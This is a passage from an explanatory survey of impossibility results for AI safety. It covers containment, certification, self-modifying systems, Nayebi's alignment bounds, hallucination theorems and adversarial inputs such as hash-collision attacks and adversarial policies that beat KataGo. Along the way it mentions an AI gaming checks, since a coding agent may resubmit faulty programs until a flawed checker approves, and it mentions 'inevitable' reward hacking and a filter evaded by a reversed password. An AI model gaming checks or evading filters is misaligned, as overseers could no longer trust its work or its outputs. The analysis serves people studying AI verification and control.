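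In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty limits relevant to AI, including the containment theorem, and sort them by mechanism. The halting problem, Gödel's theorem and the containment theorem are limits on deduction. Other limits arise because different inner workings can produce the same observable behavior, because finite experience fits many theories, because some goals conflict, or because a computation needs too much time or memory. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive limits rule out "100%-guarantees for security".

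In their table, they also mark the impossibility of containing advanced AI as proven, the impossibility of explaining it as unproven, and the impossibility of controlling it as proven only "under degenerate conditions". They found that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Drafts of the journal article had circulated since 2016, so the standard reply appeared before the article did. The journalist Pearson (2016) reported the suggestion that even if no algorithm can predict another's behavior, people might still build one that behaves properly from the start. Manuel Alfonseca was unconvinced, writing that if superintelligent AI were possible, making sure that it never harmed anyone "would not be feasible".

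*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a fuller version. It accepts the theorem but rejects the press's interpretation of it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca et al. prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

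The online essay *Design, Implement and Verify* makes the point by pushing the pessimistic argument further. If Rice's theorem made safe AI impossible, it would make all useful software impossible too. In the discussion below the essay, a reader applied the argument to a program that adds two whole numbers. The example goes roughly like this:

```
def complicated_add(a, b):
    m = some_machine()
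    for i in range(a):
        m.step()                 # run m one step further
        if m.has_halted():
            return a + b - 1     # wrong answer
    return a + b
```

This program adds correctly for all inputs if and only if the machine m never stops. If m stops after $10^{30}$ steps, the program would pass every test that anyone could run and still be wrong for large enough a. No checker can tell, for every such program, whether it adds correctly. People still trust calculators, because a calculator's designer writes `return a + b` and knows why it is right, rather than taking an arbitrary program and trying to determine whether it adds.

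The disagreement is therefore about who picks the program. In Rice's theorem, an opponent picks it after seeing the checker, but in engineering the builder picks it and can choose one that comes with a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build it not to run arbitrary programs. It argues that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and that a capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. It adds that people with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle. CSER does not promise that AI will be predictable in practice, and it calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

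The proof itself reveals another weakness in the assumption. It relies on running arbitrary code safely, because T harms nobody while it is cut off from the world. So the ability to run any program doesn't by itself make a machine's safety undecidable. The difficulty arises when a harmful operation depends on the result of the computation.

### Building the guarantee in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, develop the reply into a design method. They assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every AI model whether the judge would return True for everything the model produces. They propose instead to build systems from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve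 it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. Its training does not prevent it from returning 1.3. If the designers add a last step that changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, every output lies between 0 and 1, whatever the network's weights are.

The same idea works for any property the judge can test. The system runs the model, passes the output to the judge, and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. The guarantee holds as long as the model always finishes and the judge is correct, even if nobody understands the model.

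A method like this can't certify every safe program, a limitation stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). To see why, suppose a finite rulebook certified every safe program and no unsafe one. Given any program, we could search for its certificate while running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer, watching for harm. One of the two searches would eventually succeed and reveal whether the program was safe. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can do that for every program, so every finite rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program leaves out some safe ones.

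This restricts a builder less than it seems to. If nobody can certify a safe program, the builder can add a filter that blocks the harmful output. Because the program is safe, the filter never intervenes, so the combination behaves exactly like the original, only a little more slowly, but it has a certificate. So for any harm that a filter can recognize in time, undecidability doesn't rule out any safe behavior. The builder only has to write the program in a form that makes its safety evident.

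A filter's usefulness depends largely on whether it can recognize the harm. A filter that searches outputs for the administrator's password will miss the password spelled backwards, and no one knows how to write a function that detects whether a business plan will ruin someone. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. When the judge is easy to write, it may make the model redundant. For example, a judge that checks addition by working out the sum could return that sum itself. Filters are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

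Developers must also ensure that the model always finishes. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it will, so developers cap the length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this loop may run forever even though each call ends. The judge's approval of each output also doesn't guarantee that their combined result is acceptable. Melo and colleagues would therefore give the whole agent a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit on the order of $2^{80}$ steps and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine one by one. They stress that forcing a system to halt makes its alignment decidable but doesn't make it aligned.

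### Trained networks, interpreters and time limits

The designer of the calculator had reasons to expect her program to work before she wrote it. Someone who trains a neural network chooses its architecture, data and training procedure, but an automatic process then sets the weights, and no proof comes with them. This is a serious gap in the reply, which depends on the builder having chosen the program for reasons like the calculator designer's. *Design, Implement and Verify* concludes that there is no point in trying to verify an arbitrarily complex, opaque system after it has been built.

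Particular programs can still be certified. Suppose a network has learned to add two numbers of up to three digits. There are only 1,000,000 pairs, and if a computer runs them all and finds no mistake, that proves the network correct. With numbers of up to 20 digits there are $10^{40}$ pairs, far too many to check this way. Even then, the obstacle is the amount of computation and not undecidability, because a single pass through an ordinary network, unlike a run of an arbitrary program, performs a fixed number of operations and so always finishes. The amount of computation can be prohibitive, because verifying even simple properties of networks is NP-complete.

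In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a certification procedure can have any two of three properties, but not all three. It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Exact solvers aren't tractable, tools that calculate bounds on a network's outputs over a limited region aren't complete, and a procedure that approves everything isn't sound. Agarwal also notes that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, aren't general enough for Rice's theorem to strictly apply to them.

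Part of Agarwal's argument holds however much computing power the tester has. A tester can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere. The example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if that number is greater than its one parameter, θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no inputs there can't tell them apart.

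The example supports less than Agarwal concludes from it. A tester who knows the standard can try the input 0.05, and the answer settles the matter unless θ is exactly 0.05. A tester who can read the parameter needs no queries. Agarwal says the problem would remain even if P equaled NP, but this is true only for people who test a system from outside. A developer has the weights and, if P equaled NP, could use them to check the standard properties of networks in polynomial time.

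Restricting the question to a particular program removes the undecidability only if that program doesn't accept other programs as input. The interpreter that runs Python scripts is a particular program, which people wrote and understand, but no procedure can decide, for every script, whether the interpreter will delete the user's files when running it. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues already holds for a single fixed program, `halt_harm`, with only the input varying. AI agents that write and run code also accept programs as input, and an agent that followed CSER's suggestion and never ran arbitrary code would be much less useful.

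Engineers usually limit what a script can do instead of predicting what it will do. If the interpreter has no access to certain files, a single proof about the interpreter and its surroundings covers every script, including those whose behavior no one can predict. However, an agent restricted this way can't do any work that requires those files.

Time limits help in a different way, by making it easy to check one script on one input. If the operator stops every script after a million steps, the operator can run the script on that input in an isolated copy of the system and watch what it does. Certifying the script for all inputs may still be very hard. Imagine a script that reads 40 characters, or 320 bits, checks whether they satisfy a fixed logical formula, and outputs the password if they do. Every run ends in a fraction of a second. But certifying that the script never outputs the password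 requires proving that no input satisfies the formula, and trying every input would take about $2 \times 10^{96}$ runs.

Melo and colleagues concede that alignment is decidable but "untractable" for a network whose input has $L$ bits, because exhaustive checking takes $2^L$ runs. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ runs a second would need two weeks for the $2^{80}$ runs that cover inputs of ten characters.

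### Systems that change themselves

A certificate applies to the program that someone checked, so it may no longer apply if the system then rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses this point against Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that one finite system can be checked at one moment, at least in principle, but objects that a generally intelligent system needs a guarantee for whatever finite form it may take next.

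He supports this with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. The run of a program can be written as a grid with one row for each time step. For a grid of any given size, a computer can check whether a run that stops fits inside. But the statement "no finite grid contains a run that stops" is true exactly when the program runs forever, so a procedure that could list all the true statements of this kind would solve the halting problem.

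Gumbau Mezquita then proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system's next modification. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must also be general, and so needs its own supervisor. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

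The theorem doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. If an assistant can rewrite any part of itself except a filter that blocks the password, its behavior can keep changing indefinitely and unpredictably, but the filter's guarantee still holds. Gumbau Mezquita discusses shields and similar devices, and counts them as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The filter does restrict how the assistant can modify itself, but a developer might reasonably consider that a small loss.

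Two other papers from 2026 concern the gate that decides which modifications to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. The counterexample is another form of `contrary`, an update that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. Adding randomness with a bounded chance of error doesn't remove the problem. But if each evaluation has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can try them all.

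If a gate cannot avoid mistakes, it can be designed to make them only by rejecting safe changes. Some improvements are then lost, but no harmful change gets through, and a cautious developer would accept that.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that make statistical mistakes. A gate that admits one in a thousand harmful changes will, on average, admit ten of the first ten thousand, and the total grows without limit. To keep the expected total finite, the gate must become stricter over time, for instance by admitting the nth harmful change with probability $1/n^2$. The paper's theorems imply that a classifier, a gate that estimates whether a change is safe, can't follow such a schedule without eventually refusing nearly all good changes too. The benefit from a verifier, which establishes that a change is safe, grows in proportion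 to the number of changes. Despite its title, the paper therefore strengthens the case for building systems along with their proofs.

### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures how much communication alignment requires. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M tasks, which represent different values or objectives. Each task has a function that scores each of D possible states of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different prior beliefs about the state of the world and different private information. They exchange messages until they are aligned, which means that for every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

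Nayebi proves that for some tasks and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The agents in the proof reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact, so better hardware can't lower the bound. He reasons that if alignment is hard even for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

Nayebi's tasks and priors are hard for every method, whereas the inputs that defeat a halting tester vary from tester to tester. But he proves only that such tasks exist, not that human values resemble them.

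The bound can also be small. With 10 tasks, 5 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 1,700 bits, or roughly 200 characters of text, leaving aside an unknown constant factor. A million tasks and 100 agents would need about eight gigabytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of separate values is astronomical, as it would be if every state of the world needed its own. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of values, such as those that make a system accept correction. Nayebi (2025), an earlier version, included a section on when alignment is more feasible. As in the reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, designers don't have to take on the hardest case.

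Critics reply that developers may already have most of the bits. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, supplies roughly $10^{15}$ bits. If human values are largely deducible from that text, developers need only tell the model which values to follow. The counterargument is that instructions precise enough to pick out the right values require the same information, so the bound applies wherever the bits come from. That is correct, but bits from existing text are much easier to obtain than bits from human raters, and the bound does not account for that difference.

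Nayebi's most dramatic figure is for two agents with limited computing power, a shared prior, one task and very loose tolerances. He calculates more than $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The figure comes from an upper bound on the running time of one protocol, which imitates perfect reasoners by taking enormous numbers of samples, so it doesn't establish that a faster method is impossible.

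He proves an exponential lower bound for protocols of that sampling type. For each such protocol he constructs a task on which two agents need on the order of $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the number of states. He concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that systems will find ways to score well on an objective while defeating its purpose. But the agents' priors in these tasks differ by only about $e^{-D}$, which is around $10^{-43}$ with 100 states, and priors that close assign almost the same probability to every event. The agents need the samples to detect a disagreement about an event that both consider almost certain never to happen. Such a disagreement matters only if the event would be catastrophic enough to outweigh those odds, or if someone is able to bring it about.

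## The view that unavoidable errors can be too improbable to matter

As with Nayebi's hardest tasks, the issue in a dispute between two papers on hallucination is how probable the unavoidable failures are. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that for every language model there is a possible world in which it answers infinitely many questions wrongly. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of a wrong answer as close to zero as anyone likes.

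### A truth that contradicts the models

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that returns text for every text input. They assume a ground-truth function f that gives each input one correct output. A model hallucinates in their sense if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. The output doesn't have to be plausible, confident or about a fact. A right answer worded differently from f's counts as a hallucination, and so does "I don't know", unless f gives exactly that answer.

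The proof is another diagonal construction. Suppose a program can list the models one by one, as it can for all models that run in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues include every existing language model. Each stage of a model's training gets its own row in a table, and each possible input gets a column. With yes-or-no questions, the table might begin like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
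|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Ground truth f | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row gives the correct answers, which are the opposite of those on the diagonal. Model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, so the correct answer is "no". The same applies to every other model and the question with its number, so every model is wrong at least once.

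Xu and colleagues allow any text as an answer so that every model makes infinitely many errors. They choose the correct answer to question i to be a text that none of the first i models on their list outputs for that question. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every later question. In general, model k is right on at most k − 1 questions.

A program can compute the truth f by running the listed models and choosing a different answer, so a model that is always right exists but isn't on the list. No program can list exactly the programs that always finish, so for computable models in general, Xu and colleagues take one model at a time and construct a truth that it gets wrong. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which all computable models get the same truth wrong. No program can compute that truth, because any program that did would itself be one of the models.

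The opponent here chooses the correct answers, which gives it much more power than the opponent in Turing's proof, who knows the tester and chooses the question. Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) illustrates this with a questioner who asks a model what 1 + 1 is. When the model answers 2, the questioner insists that the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the questioner insists on 4. The model is wrong every time, but only because the questioner keeps changing the answer.

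Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real world, but this doesn't follow. The theorem guarantees that each model gets some possible truth wrong, which might not be the actual truth about geography, for instance. Their argument is stronger for a list of problems whose answers don't depend on the model, such as satisfiability (if P ≠ NP) and deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. However, the ordinary hardness theorems already guarantee failures on these problems.

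Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as databases, programmed guardrails or human control. The theorem may not apply to a model with such aids, because they supply information about f that the training examples lack. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities.

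### Hallucination probability

Suzuki and colleagues use a more forgiving definition of a correct answer. Each input s has a set $F_0(s)$ of acceptable outputs, which can include many wordings. It can also include an admission that a question has no answer. Their example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. An answer that reports this is acceptable. If μ is the workload, the hallucination probability of a model h is

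$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\big),$$

where S is an input drawn at random from μ. This is the model's error rate, with any unacceptable refusals counted as errors.

Suzuki and colleagues' main theorem concerns a training method for which someone sets a target hallucination probability, such as 1%, and a tolerated chance of missing it because of an unlucky training sample. For every workload, some finite number of training examples is enough to meet both requirements, whatever the truth is, even if it has no patterns or isn't computable. Anyone who knows how rare long inputs are can calculate that number in advance. The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from the workload on which the model will be used, and the answer in each example to be acceptable.

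The method in the proof, which they call the Rote Memorizer, simply stores its training data:

```
def train(examples):
    table = {}
    for question, answer in examples:
        table[question] = answer

    def model(question):
        return table.get(question, "")   # empty text if never seen

    return model
```

The method works even when no program can compute all the correct answers, because a program can store any finite table of them. Common questions enter the table early. A question still missing after a very large number of examples is probably rare, and eventually the missing questions together make up only a tiny part of the workload.

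Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the Rote Memorizer for practical use, and they don't discuss the fact that it fails only by returning an empty text. Every answer in its table is acceptable, so if an empty text counts as abstention, the memorizer makes no errors, and more data makes it abstain less often.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

The two theorems can be true of the same model because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. Suppose we draw a whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2, and so on. A model answers correctly for every number below m and wrongly for all the others. It is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but the probability of drawing one of them is

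$$\sum_{i=m}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{i+1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

This is just under one in a million for m = 20 and about one in a trillion for m = 40. The example comes from Suzuki and colleagues, although they give the number i a probability of $(1/2)^i$, which would make the probabilities add up to 2.

Something similar happens in the world that contradicts every model, where the model at place k is wrong on question k and all later questions. A table with the right answers to the first million questions must therefore come after the millionth place on the list. As the memorizer stores more of the early answers, it moves further down the list, and its unavoidable run of errors starts later. The probabilities of all the questions add up to 1, so the total probability of that run shrinks toward zero.

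*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) examines the same distinction in another model of learning. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection the algorithm knows. At each step the adversary reveals a new string from the language, and the algorithm must output an unrevealed string from the same language. An algorithm that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 20 in the first million steps, and its error rate tends to zero.

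Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can guarantee finitely many errors, but one can guarantee that its error rate approaches zero. For any rate above zero, they also construct a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but none can guarantee a lower one. On one collection, the adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. An infinite number of errors is therefore compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100%. All these collections are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, can contain all their languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that for any countable collection, an algorithm can guarantee finitely many errors.

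### The appeal to Shannon

Whether very improbable errors matter isn't a mathematical question, and Suzuki and colleagues accept that the answer can depend on the application. They argue from the precedent of Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of information theory that also disregards a large set of cases because the set has a small probability. The theorem concerns a long sequence of m independent random symbols, each with entropy H (the average information per symbol, in bits). A code needs only slightly more than mH bits to store such a sequence if we accept a small chance that it can't store the sequence that occurs.

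For example, suppose a coin lands heads a tenth of the time. A thousand tosses have $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes, so a code with a separate entry for each one needs 1,000 bits. A code that covers only the outcomes with at most 150 heads needs 606 bits. The chance of getting an outcome it doesn't cover is less than one in three million, even though it covers fewer than one in $2^{394}$ of the possible outcomes. With longer sequences, this kind of code can approach the coin's entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss.

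Engineers have relied on this kind of reasoning for decades, so it is a good reply to anyone alarmed by the word "infinite". It is less reassuring about AI. The engineer knows how the coin behaves and can calculate the chance of failure, but nobody has an equally exact description of the questions people ask a chatbot. People can also choose questions to make a chatbot fail, whereas the coin's outcomes aren't chosen to defeat the code.

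### What the memorizer costs

The Rote Memorizer needs an enormous amount of data. According to the proof, the following number of examples is enough:

$$m > \frac{2|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\varepsilon_H}\,\ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\varepsilon_T}.$$

Here |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, $\varepsilon_H$ is the target for the hallucination probability, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the tolerated chance of missing it. The length n must be large enough that longer inputs make up at most half of $\varepsilon_H$. (The paper's statement of the result has the infinite set of all strings where the proof has the alphabet, evidently a misprint.)

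With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and n set to 20, strings can be only slightly longer than "what is language". The factor $27^{21}$ alone is then about $1.1 \times 10^{30}$. With both targets at 1%, the whole formula gives about $1.7 \times 10^{34}$ examples. This is more than the proof needs, because there are only about $4.4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of up to 20 characters, and using that number in the same proof gives about $6 \times 10^{32}$. That is still about $10^{19}$ times the 30 trillion tokens of a large pretraining run. Each additional character multiplies the requirement by more than 27.

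A cleverer learner can't avoid exponential growth under the same assumptions. Suppose we know only that inputs have at most 20 characters. An opponent could make all $4.4 \times 10^{28}$ strings equally likely and give each one an arbitrary answer. After $2 \times 10^{28}$ examples, any learner has seen fewer than half the strings and can't infer the remaining answers from those it has seen. On average, it will be wrong at least half the time. Suzuki and colleagues prove a general result of this kind from the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no learner does well on every possible truth).

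They stress that real language models don't necessarily need this much data. The numbers are so large because the theorem has to cover every truth, including those with no patterns. They write that theorists will need stronger assumptions about natural language to prove that a learner can succeed with a practical amount of data.

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about generative models. It proved that truthful training data alone can't guarantee that a model won't hallucinate, even when the learner has only two hypotheses to choose between. The learner also needs built-in assumptions that match the facts.

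So the critics of inevitability are right that the diagonal theorem doesn't show that a language model must make errors often, or explain the errors people see. Those errors need another explanation, such as the statistical one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). But the positive theorem doesn't show that a low error rate is achievable in practice, since nobody can collect $10^{32}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues correctly say that when hallucinations are a problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm rather than in an innate limit. But if there can never be enough data, the difference won't matter much to users.

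Unlike the diagonal theorem, the lower bound on data guarantees frequent errors at any feasible amount of training. But it too depends on an opponent who makes the correct answers arbitrary. Real questions have patterns, and a learner that knows the rule for addition doesn't need to store every sum. How low a real model's error rate can go depends on how much of the truth follows from patterns it can learn, which neither theorem addresses.

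### When use differs from training

If the questions missing from the memorizer's table make up 1% of the training workload but 30% of what users later ask, the error rate rises to 30% and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also requires every training answer to be acceptable, which is a demanding condition. Suzuki and colleagues note that it would be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. Even this weaker condition fails when the most frequent answer is a popular misconception.

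Bowen Xu rejects both papers' conclusions. He objects to the diagonal theorem by pointing out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the number of possible cases is finite and a large enough training set would contain them all. He also thinks that "I don't know" shouldn't count as a wrong answer. He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become rare in what he calls a closed world, where the conditions of use match those of training. But he argues that hallucination is inevitable in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past and new tasks keep appearing.

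His argument concerns generalization, the step from seen cases to unseen ones. Developers can correct a model when it contradicts its training data. But if it extends a pattern wrongly to new cases, they can correct only the errors they find, and others will remain. Having the model abstain on every new case isn't a good solution, because a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. A second model that detects errors would also have to generalize, so it could be wrong for the same reason.

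This objection correctly identifies the condition that real deployments are most likely to break, but it establishes less than the word "inevitable" suggests. The philosopher David Hume argued that no amount of past experience guarantees that a prediction will be right. This means we can't rule out errors in advance, but it doesn't establish how many there will be. Bowen Xu himself accepts that developers can often make hallucinations negligible in sufficiently restricted domains.

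### Extensions of the impossibility theorem

Researchers still present the diagonal theorem as a practical limit. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites it under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling". Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use it to argue that larger models can't eliminate hallucination. They add that undecidable questions, such as whether a loop in a program will end, are "not contrived examples but questions users naturally pose". An adversary can't change the answers to such questions, so this argument is stronger than one based on a ground truth constructed to make the model fail. But they again prove that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, which doesn't establish how often it fails.

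Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the construction to models that choose their outputs at random. For each model they pick one question and declare the model's most probable answer wrong, so the model errs on that question with a probability of at least 1 divided by the number of possible outputs. If the outputs are strings of 20 characters from our alphabet, the guaranteed error probability is only about $2 \times 10^{-29}$, even on the question chosen to make the model fail. They also prove that a model can avoid these errors entirely by retrieving answers from an outside source, but they define that source as having the right answer to every question, which no real database has.

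*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a conditional impossibility result. When a model's internal components compete over a fact they all hold, the model can't combine their contributions in a way that satisfies four requirements at once, including truthful reporting and no more confidence than the components support. Karpowicz notes that an overconfident answer may still be correct, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum rate of false answers.

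Abstaining prevents wrong answers, but it can also leave answerable questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that judge whether statements are true, given a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic. Some statements can be proved in the theory and others can be disproved. A program that searches for both proofs and disproofs will eventually settle all of these, but it runs forever on the rest. Imamura shows that a program that must always finish can't answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it is free to abstain on all others. It has to stop searching at some point, and it can't in general rule out that a proof lies a little further on.

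Imamura describes this as a worst-case theorem and doesn't use it to estimate error rates. How many correct answers a system must withhold in practice depends on how well it can tell them from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time, although its stated confidence matches its accuracy well overall. Reducing its error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

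### Limited memory

The Rote Memorizer also has unlimited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a learner with limited memory. In their model, a small number of facts are scattered at random among a vast number of plausible claims, and all the other claims are false. The learner sees every fact in training, so it has perfect data and nothing to guess, but it must store what it has learned in a limited number of bits.

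A learner that has to accept every fact provably needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact to keep the share of falsehoods it accepts down to ε. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about one falsehood in a thousand. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, it accepts about a thousand falsehoods per fact. In that case, about 21 bits per fact would be enough to store the whole list of facts exactly and make no errors.

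Guo and Li also show that when training rewards accurate probabilities and memory is limited, a model's best strategy is to be confident about all the facts and some of the falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about everything, scores worse. They found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on made-up identification numbers and the ISBNs of real books.

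A stricter threshold for accepting claims makes a learner accept fewer falsehoods but reject more facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate this trade-off in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. With 10 bits of memory per fact, a learner that accepts only half the facts could reduce its rate of accepted falsehoods from one in a thousand to about one in four million. They also show that learning general rules and storing isolated facts compete for the same memory, so a model can become better at the rules while remaining unreliable about the facts.

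Unlike the diagonal theorem, these results set a minimum error rate, and they hold even without an opponent who knows the model. But each extra bit per fact halves that minimum, and a model that can look facts up doesn't have to store them.

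## The view that hardness matters when someone searches for hard inputs

Suzuki and colleagues proved a guarantee for questions that arrive by chance, at the same rates as in training. An attacker doesn't send questions at those rates. On an intermediate view, a rare failing input is dangerous only when someone picks the inputs, so worst-case analysis describes a system's security better than its ordinary use.

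How well the rarity of failures protects a system depends on how an attacker searches for them. Suppose a system fails on one input in a trillion. An attacker who can only guess at random, 1,000 times a second, will need about 32 years on average to find a failure. An attacker who has the code, or who can tell from the output that a guess came close, may need only minutes.

The searcher doesn't have to be hostile. A coding agent might keep revising a program until a checker approves it. If the checker wrongly approves one faulty program in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 faulty versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

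### Hash tables

A hash table is a common way to store data so that a program can find it quickly. A function calculates a slot number from each item's key, such as a user name, and the program goes straight to that slot. If several keys share a slot, the program has to compare them one by one.

Suppose a program uses a function to assign 100,000 keys to 100,000 slots. If the function spreads the keys at random, the program makes about 50,000 comparisons. If every key lands in the same slot, the program compares each new key with all the earlier ones, which takes about five billion comparisons. The probability of this happening by chance is one in $10^{499995}$, so an engineer who considered only ordinary inputs could ignore it, but someone who knows the function can deliberately choose keys that share a slot.

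In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Crosby and Wallach attacked real software with deliberately hard inputs. One target was Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intruders. They sent it chosen packets, using less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem. After six minutes, the server running Bro was using all its processor time on them and dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

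Their remedy was universal hashing, in which the program picks its function at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. In a suitable family, any two keys have at most a one in 100,000 chance of sharing a slot. Since 100,000 keys form about five billion pairs, the expected number of comparisons is about 50,000 whichever keys the attacker sends, the same as for random keys. Crosby and Wallach found that these functions can perform about as well as ordinary ones. Even so, Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed in December 2011 that several of the main languages for building websites still had the weakness.

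*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* gives a similar example with quicksort, a common sorting method that typically takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps to sort n items but $n^2$ in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps typically and a trillion in the worst case.

In both cases, attackers exploited the worst case of a particular program, and its author could replace that program. Finding a key and sorting a list are easy problems that other algorithms solve quickly on every input, so neither weakness results from a hardness theorem.

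### Superhuman Go programs

Neural networks have proved harder to repair. KataGo is a freely available program that plays the board game Go better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The opponents play Go poorly but win by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts can learn to do this without a computer's help.

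Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Newly trained opponents won 91% of games against a version trained on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, 81% against one that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one with a different network architecture. Some of the defenses stopped the attacks that researchers already knew, but most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the original attack.

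The remedy for hash tables is hard to apply to AI systems. A hash function only has to spread keys, which a vast number of functions do equally well. Go programs have to find good moves, and even those trained separately can share a weakness. The attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, so picking a program at random for each game would probably have given little protection.

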